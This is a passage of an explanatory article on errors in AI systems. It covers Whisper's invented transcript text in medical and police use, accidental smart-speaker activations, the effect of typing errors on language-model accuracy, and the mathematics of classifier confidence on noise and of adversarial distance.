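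Whisper had improved by December 2023, when the researchers sent the 187 segments again and only 12 still produced invented text. Some of that drop would have happened without any change to Whisper, because a segment that failed in one of two runs may well succeed in a third. But 312 of the 374 transcripts from the spring contained invented text, so an unchanged service should have failed far more than 12 times. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the improvement to an update that OpenAI made that November.

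An update to OpenAI's service does not change the copies of Whisper that people have downloaded and run themselves. Zolkepli also points out that developers have trained newer recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. Words in those transcripts that nobody said can then become wrong labels in another system's training data.

### From one segment to a whole conversation

An error in 1% of segments sounds rare, but a conversation has many segments. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*, a linguistics blog post about the study, works out the chance that a conversation of 100 segments contains no invention:

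0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

So 63% of such conversations would contain at least one. With the measured rate of 1.4%, the chance of a clean transcript falls to 24%, and with the 1.7% for speakers with aphasia it falls to 18%. (The post gives 15% for aphasia, but it uses 0.019, which is the study's p-value and not the error rate.)

This calculation assumes that segments fail independently, which is doubtful. A conversation usually has the same speakers, room and microphone throughout, so a humming fan that causes errors in one segment is likely to cause them in others. A reader of the blog suggested that perhaps 90% of interviews are almost free of errors, while the other 10% have invented text in nearly a tenth of their segments. The average would still be about 1% per segment, but about 90% of conversations would be clean instead of 37%.

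If the rate varies between conversations around an average of 1%, the share of conversations with no invented text must be higher than 37%. Koenecke and colleagues do not report how the 187 segments were spread over the 437 speakers, which would show how far the failures cluster. Clustering does not change the total amount of invented text, but it concentrates that text in fewer transcripts, probably those of the same people repeatedly.

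### Medical notes without the recording

In October 2024 the Associated Press published *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an investigation of Whisper's use in medicine and other fields. Burke and Schellmann interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. One researcher had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings that he inspected, and a developer had found it in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts.

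These rates look far worse than 1%, but they are per transcript, not per segment. If each segment had a 1% chance of containing an invention, independently of the others, a meeting of 160 segments would have an 80% chance of at least one. The accounts are also anecdotal, and the article does not describe how its sources counted. The article is not fully independent of the field study either, because Schellmann is an author of both.

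Burke and Schellmann reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla that transcribes and summarises consultations. Nabla estimated that the tool had handled 7 million visits. OpenAI had recommended against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts".

Nabla's tool erased the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." If a transcript lists a drug for a patient and the recording is gone, the only check is the memory of the people who were in the room. In one of the article's examples, from the same research recordings, Whisper invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

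The article does not describe any patient whose care suffered. Burke and Schellmann note that such effects are hard to study because consultations are confidential, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

Two days later, Nabla (2024) replied that it used its own model, which it had trained from Whisper with 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio. Its software also splits each draft note into single facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and other information about the patient. Clinicians then review the note, and they can keep the audio if their employer allows it and the patient agrees.

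The automatic check can catch facts that the summary adds to the transcript. It is much less useful when the speech recogniser invents a sentence, because that sentence is in the transcript and will appear to confirm the note. The main protection is therefore the clinician's review, which should work best soon after the visit and should be more likely to catch a bizarre drug than an invented dose that is plausible.

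In a second post, Nabla (2024) reported that its model had added no invented text when transcribing the 187 segments from AphasiaBank. This is evidence that the retraining changed something. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), from a security organisation for the health sector, also warned against assuming that Nabla's product had Whisper's faults. But Nabla ran the test itself, using segments chosen because another model had failed on them, and short interview clips differ from medical consultations. A stronger test would compare its notes with recordings of real visits, including the pauses while a doctor examines the patient or types.

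### A police officer becomes a frog

In December 2025, software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio wrote that an officer in Heber City, Utah, had turned into a frog. In FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant said that Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Another officer's account, in the AI Incident Database, names a Harry Potter film instead and also mentions a magic book that granted wishes.

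This error differs from Whisper's hallucinations because the frog was based on sound in the recording. The software may have transcribed the film's dialogue correctly and then treated it as part of the incident. Filtering out audio without speech would not have helped, since the unwanted sound was speech.

An officer noticed the frog when reading the draft, and the case became a funny story, which Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) spread more widely. A threat or a confession from a crime drama would be harder to spot. This risk is inferred from how the error arose, and nothing like it happened in Heber City.

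### Smart speakers that wake by mistake

Smart speakers have a narrower task than recognisers such as Whisper, which is to listen for a wake word such as "Alexa". A small program on the device does this and normally sends audio to the company only after detecting the word. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, examined this program on an Amazon Echo. The program gave each possible wake word a score from 0 to 1 and woke the device if the score was above 0.57. When the Echo was playing music, which makes a user harder to hear, the threshold dropped to 0.43. With a lower threshold, the device misses fewer real wake words but wakes by mistake more often.

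A larger recogniser in the cloud then checks the audio. If it doesn't detect the wake word, it stops the recording, but by then the Echo has uploaded at least a second or two of sound. If it also mistakes the sound for the wake word, the upload can easily last ten seconds or more.

Schönherr and colleagues placed eleven smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, played them television, news and read speech, and used light sensors to detect when the speakers woke. They replayed each suspicious passage ten times and removed cases where someone had said the wake word or a related word. The table shows the results for the English wake words in 288 hours of audio, excluding a separate set of dinner-party recordings.

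| Wake word | Accidental triggers | Hours of audio per trigger |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" (Microsoft) | 197 | 1.5 |
| "Alexa" (Amazon) | 99 | 2.9 |
| "Computer" (Amazon) | 77 | 3.7 |
| "Amazon" (Amazon) | 57 | 5.1 |
| "Echo" (Amazon) | 43 | 6.7 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 16 | 18 |
| "Hey Siri" (Apple) | 8 | 36 |

Many triggers sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer", and "a city" for "Hey Siri". The check in the cloud accepted about half of the triggers for some wake words, but only 8 of the 197 for "Cortana".

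Noise without speech hardly ever woke the devices. A ringing phone and a car horn in television shows woke them, but six hours of environmental noise produced no triggers. At the rate measured for speech, six hours would have produced about ten triggers across the seven wake words. Whisper behaves very differently over noise. A wake-word detector only checks whether a sound matches one short pattern, and most noises do not match it.

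Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix shows to smart speakers in the United States and Britain. The worst devices activated by mistake 0.40 times an hour on average. The often-quoted figure of 0.95 an hour is a peak recorded for a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. Unclear or foreign speech seemed to cause more false activations, which suggests a higher risk for people with an unfamiliar accent.

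The two studies disagree strongly about Apple's HomePod. Dubois and colleagues found that it woke 0.38 times an hour, more than ten times the rate in the table. One likely reason is that Schönherr and colleagues counted only triggers that worked again on replay, while Dubois and colleagues found that most activations appeared in less than a quarter of their repetitions. The studies also used different shows and software versions. Both are old for this technology, so their rates may not describe current devices.

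An accidental upload is a small loss of privacy even if nobody listens to it, and sometimes people did listen. Schönherr and colleagues note that the press revealed in 2019 that manufacturers' employees were listening to recordings to transcribe and annotate them, and that many companies paused the practice.

### The conversation that an Echo sent

In the 2018 case, the device also acted on what it had misheard. A couple in Portland, Oregon, were talking about hardwood floors when their Echo recorded them and sent the audio to one of the husband's employees, who phoned to warn them. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* quotes Amazon's explanation, which describes four mishearings. The Echo mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and the talk that followed for a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched more of the conversation to a name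 in the contact list. It then asked for confirmation and interpreted something else as "right".

Amazon called the chain of four mishearings unlikely. Here too, independence is a poor assumption, because each error puts the device in a state where ordinary talk is more likely to cause the next one. Once the device is waiting for a name, it tries to match whatever people say to the contact list, and once it is waiting for a confirmation, a single common word is enough. If the errors were independent and each had a chance of one in a hundred, all four would occur together once in 100 million attempts.

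Amazon had sold more than 100 million products with Alexa by 2019, so even a very rare chain of errors could happen to somebody. In 2017, a man in North Carolina reported that his Echo had sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent.

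## Why do typing errors change a language model's answer?

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters, and a typing error can replace a word's usual token with several unusual ones. The model can often recover the intended word from these tokens and the context, but its accuracy falls as errors become more frequent. Errors do the most damage when they change something the model cannot infer from the rest of the text, such as a number in an arithmetic problem.

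### How a misspelling changes the tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text. Common words become single tokens, while rare strings remain split into several.

The word "problem" is common enough to have its own token, but the tokenizer has to split the typo "porblem" into shorter ones. The split varies between tokenizers, but it might be "por", "ble" and "m". Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training and that reflects how the token is used. The model learned the embedding for "problem" from many sentences containing the word, while the one for "por" comes partly from Spanish, where it means "for". None of the three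 embeddings directly represents "problem", so the model's later layers have to reconstruct the word from the combination and the surrounding text.

Adding "um" to a sentence also makes it longer, but "um" is a familiar token and the other words keep their usual tokens. If typing errors change a model's answer because they break up those usual tokens, filler words should have little effect.

### How much accuracy do typing errors cost?

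Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* with three kinds of change. Keyboard noise replaces a character with one next to it on the keyboard, as in "expkains". A letter swap exchanges two adjacent characters, as in "meltde". The third change inserts fillers such as "um" or "you know". They applied each change to 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the words, with one wrong keystroke or swap per damaged word.

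The experiments used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Mistral, Gemma-2 and Qwen3.5) and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. BoolQ asks yes/no questions about a passage, PIQA asks which of two ways of doing a physical task would work, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B at a severity of 10%.

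| Benchmark | Clean | Keyboard noise | Letter swaps | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| PIQA | 89.2% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 88.4% |
| HellaSwag | 86.3% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 87.3% |
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

Fillers barely lowered scores, even at 30% severity. Misspellings at the same severity lowered the average score across all models and benchmarks from 74% to below 40%. With keyboard noise, Qwen scored 49.4% on PIQA, no better than random guessing.

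Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is the most fragile. This holds for letter swaps, which at 10% severity lowered the four models' scores by an average of 24 points on the arithmetic problems and 16 on PIQA. Keyboard noise reversed the order, with average losses of 13 points on arithmetic and 16 on PIQA. A 16-point loss on PIQA is also more serious than it looks, because guessing alone scores 50%.

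### Damaged numbers

Typing errors lower scores on arithmetic problems partly because some of them change the problem itself. Among problems that a model had solved in their clean form, Zhu and colleagues found that letter swaps led to a wrong answer 77% of the time if a swap hit a numeral and 33% of the time otherwise. A swap that turns "48" into "84" creates a problem with a different answer, so a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. The study describes its changes as preserving meaning, which doesn't quite fit swaps like this. But 33% is also a high failure rate, so damage to ordinary words matters too.

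A more controlled experiment used arithmetic problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. The researchers damaged either the part needed for the answer or an irrelevant stretch of the same length. Damage to the relevant part lowered the score by 21.0 points, while damage to the irrelevant part lowered it by 2.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The harm evidently depends on what information the typing error destroys and whether the context can replace it.

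### Do the fragments draw attention away?

Zhu and colleagues propose attention diversion as the main explanation. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens by giving each one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. According to this account, the fragments of a misspelt word receive too much of the total, leaving less for the words that matter. In one arithmetic problem, keyboard noise increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and fragments received 67% of the attention in the layers examined. Llama's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number copied from the text.

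That example is far from typical. With letter swaps in 10% of the words, fragments received 31% of Qwen's attention on average but only 10% of Llama's, which is about their share of the words. Still, misspelt words seem to receive somewhat more attention than they otherwise would. In a check that matched fragments to the original words, the fragments received 12.1% of the attention, compared with 7.9% for the same words spelt correctly.

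It is less clear that the extra attention causes the errors. In the experiment with irrelevant sentences, fragments attracted attention in both conditions but did clear harm in only one. When the researchers reduced the attention to unusual tokens, accuracy on arithmetic fell further, by up to 31 points. The model apparently needs the fragments to work out the intended word, so some of the extra attention may help it do that.

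#### Restoring attention, content or both

To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues ran a factorial experiment, which tests two interventions alone and in combination. They took 100 arithmetic problems per model with letter swaps in 10% of the words, and matched each fragment to the word it came from. They then ran the damaged problem with the attention scores from the clean version, with the clean embeddings (the content), or with both. They measured

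recovery = (accuracy after repair − accuracy with errors) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with errors)

so 100% means that the repair regained everything and a negative figure means that it made matters worse.

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost to letter swaps | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Recovery with clean attention | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Recovery with clean content | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
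| Recovery with both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

In Llama, restoring both clean attention and clean content regained about 24 of the 34 lost points, or 71%. Clean content alone regained 56% of the loss, while clean attention alone increased the loss by 41%. If the two repairs worked independently, restoring both would regain only 15%, so each depends heavily on the other. Clean attention alone clearly harmed every model except Mistral, where the result was uncertain. The proposed reason is that attention directed to the right place still picks up the wrong content. Clean content alone gave a statistically clear gain only in Llama.

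The estimates are rough, especially for Qwen, where a single problem accounts for 7% of the gap. The success of the double repair is also less surprising than it seems, because restoring both clean attention and clean content nearly recreates the clean problem. Its failure to ever recover the whole loss is more striking. The procedure keeps the damaged text's length, so a word split into three fragments receives its clean embedding three times. Such distortions may explain some of the shortfall, and perhaps some of the harm from restoring attention alone.

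#### Is it the fragments or the length?

Misspelt text also has more tokens, so the researchers tested whether length alone could explain the errors. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama scored 69.4% with clean text, 66.2% with neutral words added, and 64.2% with keyboard noise that produced the same number of tokens. The evidence for fragmentation in this comparison is therefore a difference of two percentage points, or ten problems. Letter swaps don't fit the fragmentation explanation, because they broke up the text as much as keyboard noise did, yet Llama scored 68.2%, higher than with the neutral words.

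The control also reproduced little of the loss it was supposed to explain. The same model at the same severity lost 5 points to keyboard noise and 1 to letter swaps in the control, compared with 18 and 28 in the main experiment.

Zhu and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. Fragmentation predicted failure better than length, token overlap or attention diversion did. However, this analysis pooled all four severities. Text with more typing errors has more fragments and also loses more information, so we can't tell from the correlation which of the two causes the failures.

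The amount of fragmentation does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. In a test on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, simulated scanning errors broke arithmetic problems into more fragments than letter swaps did, but accuracy was 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps, against 95% for clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce familiar fragments. Their experiments support lost or distorted content as a cause more strongly than diverted attention.

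### Does reasoning make up for the errors?

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Zhu and colleagues found that typing errors lowered the score of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, more with this reasoning on high than with it off, even though reasoning might give a model a chance to notice and correct a misspelling. Keyboard noise in 10% of the words lowered the score by 14.7 points with reasoning on high and 9.3 points with it off. For letter swaps, the losses were 8.7 and 5.0 points.

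These tests used only 100 questions per benchmark, and one benchmark accounts for most of the difference. On HellaSwag, the loss from keyboard noise was 6 points without reasoning and 23 with it. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss, from 16 points to 8. Without HellaSwag, the average losses are 10.3 and 12.0 points. That gap is far too small to mean much with so few questions.

A prompting method that loses more accuracy to typing errors can still give better results on misspelt text. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had to answer arithmetic problems directly, it scored 42% on clean text and 40% with letter swaps. When the instructions asked it to reason step by step, it scored 90% and 70%. Reasoning increased the loss from 2 points to 20, but accuracy on the misspelt problems was still 30 points higher with it.

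*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tests language models that use software tools, with noise in both users' requests and the tools' output. This noise includes more than typing errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about them. Reasoning models were less robust than others in most scenarios. The suggested cause is that they train on carefully cleaned data and then invent information that makes the noise look sensible. If so, noise can lead to spurious behaviour as well as changed decisions.

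*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests how well models handle individual characters in error-free text, such as finding which strings contain a given letter. Qwen3.6-27B did worse with reasoning on when it had one worked example, while reasoning made little difference to Gemma4-31B. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, was almost perfect on two of the tasks. Neither benchmark repeats the GPT-5.4 comparison. Their results are a good reason not to rely on reasoning to repair noisy text, but it would take a larger test to establish whether reasoning generally makes typing errors more harmful.

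### Why spell-checking recovers only part of the loss

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the fragments with the original tokens, all four open models regained their full accuracy. A perfect spell-checker would therefore solve the problem, but real ones have to guess the original word, which helped in some conditions and hurt in others. The table shows recovery at 10% severity, on the same scale as before.

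| Remedy | BoolQ, keyboard noise | BoolQ, letter swaps | GSM8K, keyboard noise | GSM8K, letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +30% | −10% | +13% | −29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B repairs the text first | −600% | −620% | +50% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B repairs the text first | +114% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A wrong correction can do more damage than the misspelling, because a fluent but wrong word changes the meaning without any sign of an error, while a fragment at least shows that something is unusual. A simple spell-checker will miss a typo that turns "from" into "form", since "form" is also a word. The researchers also built a corrector that replaced suspicious words with similar dictionary words. It restored the right word 67% to 70% of the time, but accuracy did not clearly improve for any model on either benchmark.

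Numbers are harder still. "84" is as valid as "48", and no dictionary can show which one the writer intended.

Self-repair, in which the model first rewrites the text, can also change words that were correct. On BoolQ, it reduced accuracy from 73% to 13% by altering passages that the questions depended on. Random yes/no answers would score around 50%, so many of the outputs were probably not usable answers. Warning the model about typing errors also lowered accuracy in all four conditions.

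Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the link between attention and content, arguing that each remedy repairs only one of the two. That seems wrong for spell-checking, which changes the text before tokenization, so correctly restoring a word restores both the right content and the right attention. Typos that the spell-checker misses or corrects wrongly are enough to explain the results.

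### Other languages and more realistic errors

People make typing errors in partly predictable ways. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a generator that imitates some of these patterns. It replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps letters using the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages. It never changes the first letter of a word, is more likely to alter longer words, and swaps only letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. It also leaves numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words, which removes the main difficulty with the arithmetic results above.

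Human judges rated an average of 10 out of 15 English MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 from a cruder generator that ignored the keyboard. The realistic errors were also usually less harmful. At an error rate of 70% of words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 38.8% on arithmetic with MulTypo and 12.0% with the cruder errors. One possible reason is that the models' training text contained similar human errors. The cruder method may also have damaged numbers, which would help explain why the difference was much smaller on the other tasks.

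Typing errors reduced performance more on arithmetic than on simple classification, even when they left the numbers unchanged. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, ranging from 1 to 13 billion parameters. The Qwen models' average score on multilingual arithmetic fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest error rate. An error rate of 10% hardly affected the Qwen models on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another.

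Larger models were usually less sensitive to typing errors. At an error rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%. OLMo showed a similar trend, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. Training models to follow instructions raised their clean scores but did not make them more robust, and adding worked examples to the question did not reduce the loss either.

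The next table gives the loss by language, again as a share of the clean score at an error rate of 10%.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% (a gain) | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | −0.2% (a gain) | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
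| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages that use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training data. Hindi and Bengali mostly fit this pattern. But the ranking is loose. Qwen lost less in Russian than in English, and Gemma's small gains suggest that differences of a few per cent may be chance. The languages also appear in different sets of tasks. Gemma models were more robust to errors when translating from English than into it, probably because the errors were then in English.

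The generator does not cover Chinese, which people usually type by spelling out the sound and choosing a character. Zhu and colleagues tested Chinese arithmetic and found a 30-point loss from "keyboard" errors. However, they created these errors by replacing characters with their neighbours in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, and few people would make that mistake while typing.

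### Typing errors in messages to a doctor

In medicine, a changed answer could keep a patient at home who should see a doctor. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered messages in 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. They gave the messages to GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, and classified the replies by whether they advised managing at home, visiting a clinician, or using a resource such as a lab test.

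Two of the nine alterations are noise in the sense used here. One inserted or replaced letters at 3% of the character positions, or roughly one error every six words. The other added extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of the positions. Other alterations changed capital letters, punctuation or the patient's gender. One made the tone more uncertain ("well", "maybe"), and another made it more colourful ("wow", "really").

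Tone can tell a clinician something about how worried or ill a patient is, so it is not noise. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the messages to change their tone, which adds words and could alter more than the style.

The models' answers vary somewhat even when they receive the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted that variation. The table gives the remaining increase, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

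| Alteration | Answers that changed | Changes towards self-care | Wrong changes towards self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.01 | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.79 |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 |
| Colourful tone | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 |

The last column covers only cases that clinicians had answered. Typing errors made the advice less stable but didn't clearly push it towards self-care on this question, although they reduced recommendations to visit a clinician by 1.90 points. Extra spaces shifted the advice more clearly towards less care, and colourful language shifted it the most. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions for all nine alterations. But in the study's results, changed answers in either direction increased by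 about 7 points on average, and the average shift towards self-care was 4.55 points.

The effects also differed by gender. With extra spaces added, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Across most alterations, they advised women more often than men against a visit that clinicians considered necessary. On the question about managing at home, answers changed more for men, but the models were more likely to wrongly advise women to look after themselves. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed gender markers and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed. Clinicians had labelled only about 140 of the cases, so the error comparisons by gender rest on few distinct patients, however many times each model answered.

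In a separate test with 1,333 cases, mostly medical exam questions, typing errors reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points. Nearly every other change to the text reduced it by a similar amount, including putting the text in capitals and swapping the patient's gender. Broken tokens do not easily explain such uniform losses. The models may have memorised some of the published exam questions and done worse whenever the wording changed, though the study did not test this.

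GPT-4 and Llama-3 are old models, and newer ones may behave differently. Human readers might also change their advice when a message is full of errors. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four models with 36 medical students and found that changes of tone and gender affected the models' decisions more than the students'. They did not test typing errors, so models and people have still to be compared on those.

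## Why can random noise yield a confident wrong answer, and what can be proved about it?

A classifier can be confident about pure static because it must divide 100% probability among the categories it learned, and ordinary training does not control how it does this for inputs far from the training images. Random noise added to a real photograph affects the classifier less than the size of the noise suggests, because its effects mostly cancel out. But if the classifier even occasionally misclassifies noisy photographs, there is usually a much smaller change that would cause an error every time. The same mathematics can be used to build classifiers that provably resist small changes.

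### Confidence about static

An image classifier computes a score for each category, such as "cat" or "truck", and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class k) = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

The probabilities add up to 1, and "none of these" is not normally among the categories, so static gets a label whatever the scores are. Whisper, by contrast, could have written nothing. If ten categories have equal scores, each gets 10%, which is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but in practice the scores are often far from equal.

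*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measured the confidence (the probability of the top category) of networks trained on four standard image collections. The noise images were random or shuffled pixels, blurred and then stretched back to full contrast. The last column shows the share of these noise images that would pass a confidence threshold that lets through 95% of real test images.

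| Training images | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Noise that passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 92.8% |

A threshold would reject all the static for the digit network but very little of it for the two CIFAR networks.

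Hein and colleagues also proved that confidence approaches 100% far from the training data in networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a network classifies cats and dogs using a single number x. All its training examples lie between −3 and 3, with cats on the positive side and dogs on the negative side, and its cat score exceeds its dog score by 0.5x. The probability of "cat" is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.5x)), which is 73% at x = 2, 99.3% at x = 10 and 99.995% at x = 20. The probability keeps rising because the difference between the scores continues to grow linearly outside the range of the training data.

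In a larger network, the ReLU units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The input moves along a straight line, which can pass through each region only once because the regions are convex. After a finite number of crossings it stays in one region for good, and there the score of class k is

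α(v_k · x) + a_k

Here v_k is the list of class k's weights in that region, v_k · x is the sum of each weight times the matching input, and a_k is a constant. The gap between the score of the class with the largest v_k · x and every other score grows in proportion to α, so that class's probability tends to 1. The proof only requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, which is true of practically every trained network. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only means that α must be larger to reach the same probability.

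ReLU networks have this property, but not all classifiers do. A radial basis function network computes its scores from the input's distance to each training example, and each example's contribution shrinks to zero as that distance grows. Far from all the examples, the scores become equal, so every class gets the same probability.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to valid images. To see how much it matters in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random pixels until the network was 99.9% confident. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. After they clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the images. But multiplying by 8.1 pushes about 88% of random values past the maximum, so the clipped images were mostly saturated and no longer ordinary static.

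Training can directly reduce confidence on noise. When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over them, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell to 10.0%, with no increase in test error. However, a search for small changes to the noise images brought the average back to 98.5%. Training against such a search reduced that average to 11.2%. Confidence on the unfamiliar house numbers also fell, from 80.0% to 26.3%, but confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at about 76%, so training on noise evidently does not lower confidence on all unfamiliar images.

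### Why most of the noise cancels

Noise is more often added to a real photograph. Its possible effect on the answer is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier with two classes and d inputs. The classifier computes a score, w · x + b, where x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. It chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative.

Add independent noise ε₁, …, ε_d with standard deviation σ to the inputs. The score changes by

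w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_dε_d

The variances of independent terms add, so this sum has variance σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²) and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The noise has a typical length of σ√d. An attacker allowed a change of that length can point it along w, so that every term has the same sign. The score then moves by σ√d‖w‖, which is √d times its standard deviation under random noise.

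For example, suppose there are 10,000 inputs whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that ‖w‖ = 100. Noise with σ = 0.01 typically moves the score by about 1. An attacker who adds 0.01 wherever the weight is +1 and subtracts 0.01 wherever it is −1 moves it by 100, because these changes all push the score in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that an input with d dimensions is typically about √d times as far from a linear classifier's boundary along a random direction as along the worst direction. For an attacker who can search only within m randomly selected directions, the factor is about √(d/m). With 1% of the directions available, the attacker needs a change about ten times as large as the smallest that would work with all of them, and this may still be too small to notice in a complex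 image. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same √d scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise, and experiments with deep image classifiers agreed with the predictions.

This makes high-dimensional classifiers safe against noise in one sense, since an image can lie extremely close to the decision boundary and still keep its label when a lot of random noise is added. But this tolerance can hide how close the boundary is.

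### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned this into a formula. Suppose that the classifier gets a clean image right and that the boundary with the wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and for Gaussian noise this part has standard deviation σ, whatever the number of inputs. A noisy copy is an error if this part exceeds the distance to the boundary. The error rate is therefore

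error rate = Φ(−distance / σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Solving for the distance gives

distance to the nearest error = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate)

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, has 150,528 values. If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The typical noise has length 0.1 × √150,528, or 38.8, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image moves each value by about 0.15 of a brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

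Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still holds for them. For each test image, they measured the noise level that produced 1% errors and the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For most test images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), the two were related roughly as the formula predicts. Networks trained to resist attacks deviated the most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted. The attack may have missed closer errors, so the measured distances are upper limits.

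One photograph of a panda shows that the formula can work well but can also mislead. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", and from that rate the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at "poodle" found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed any wrong label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri", so either it mislabelled many of them or the boundary curves away from the photograph.

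### Curved boundaries

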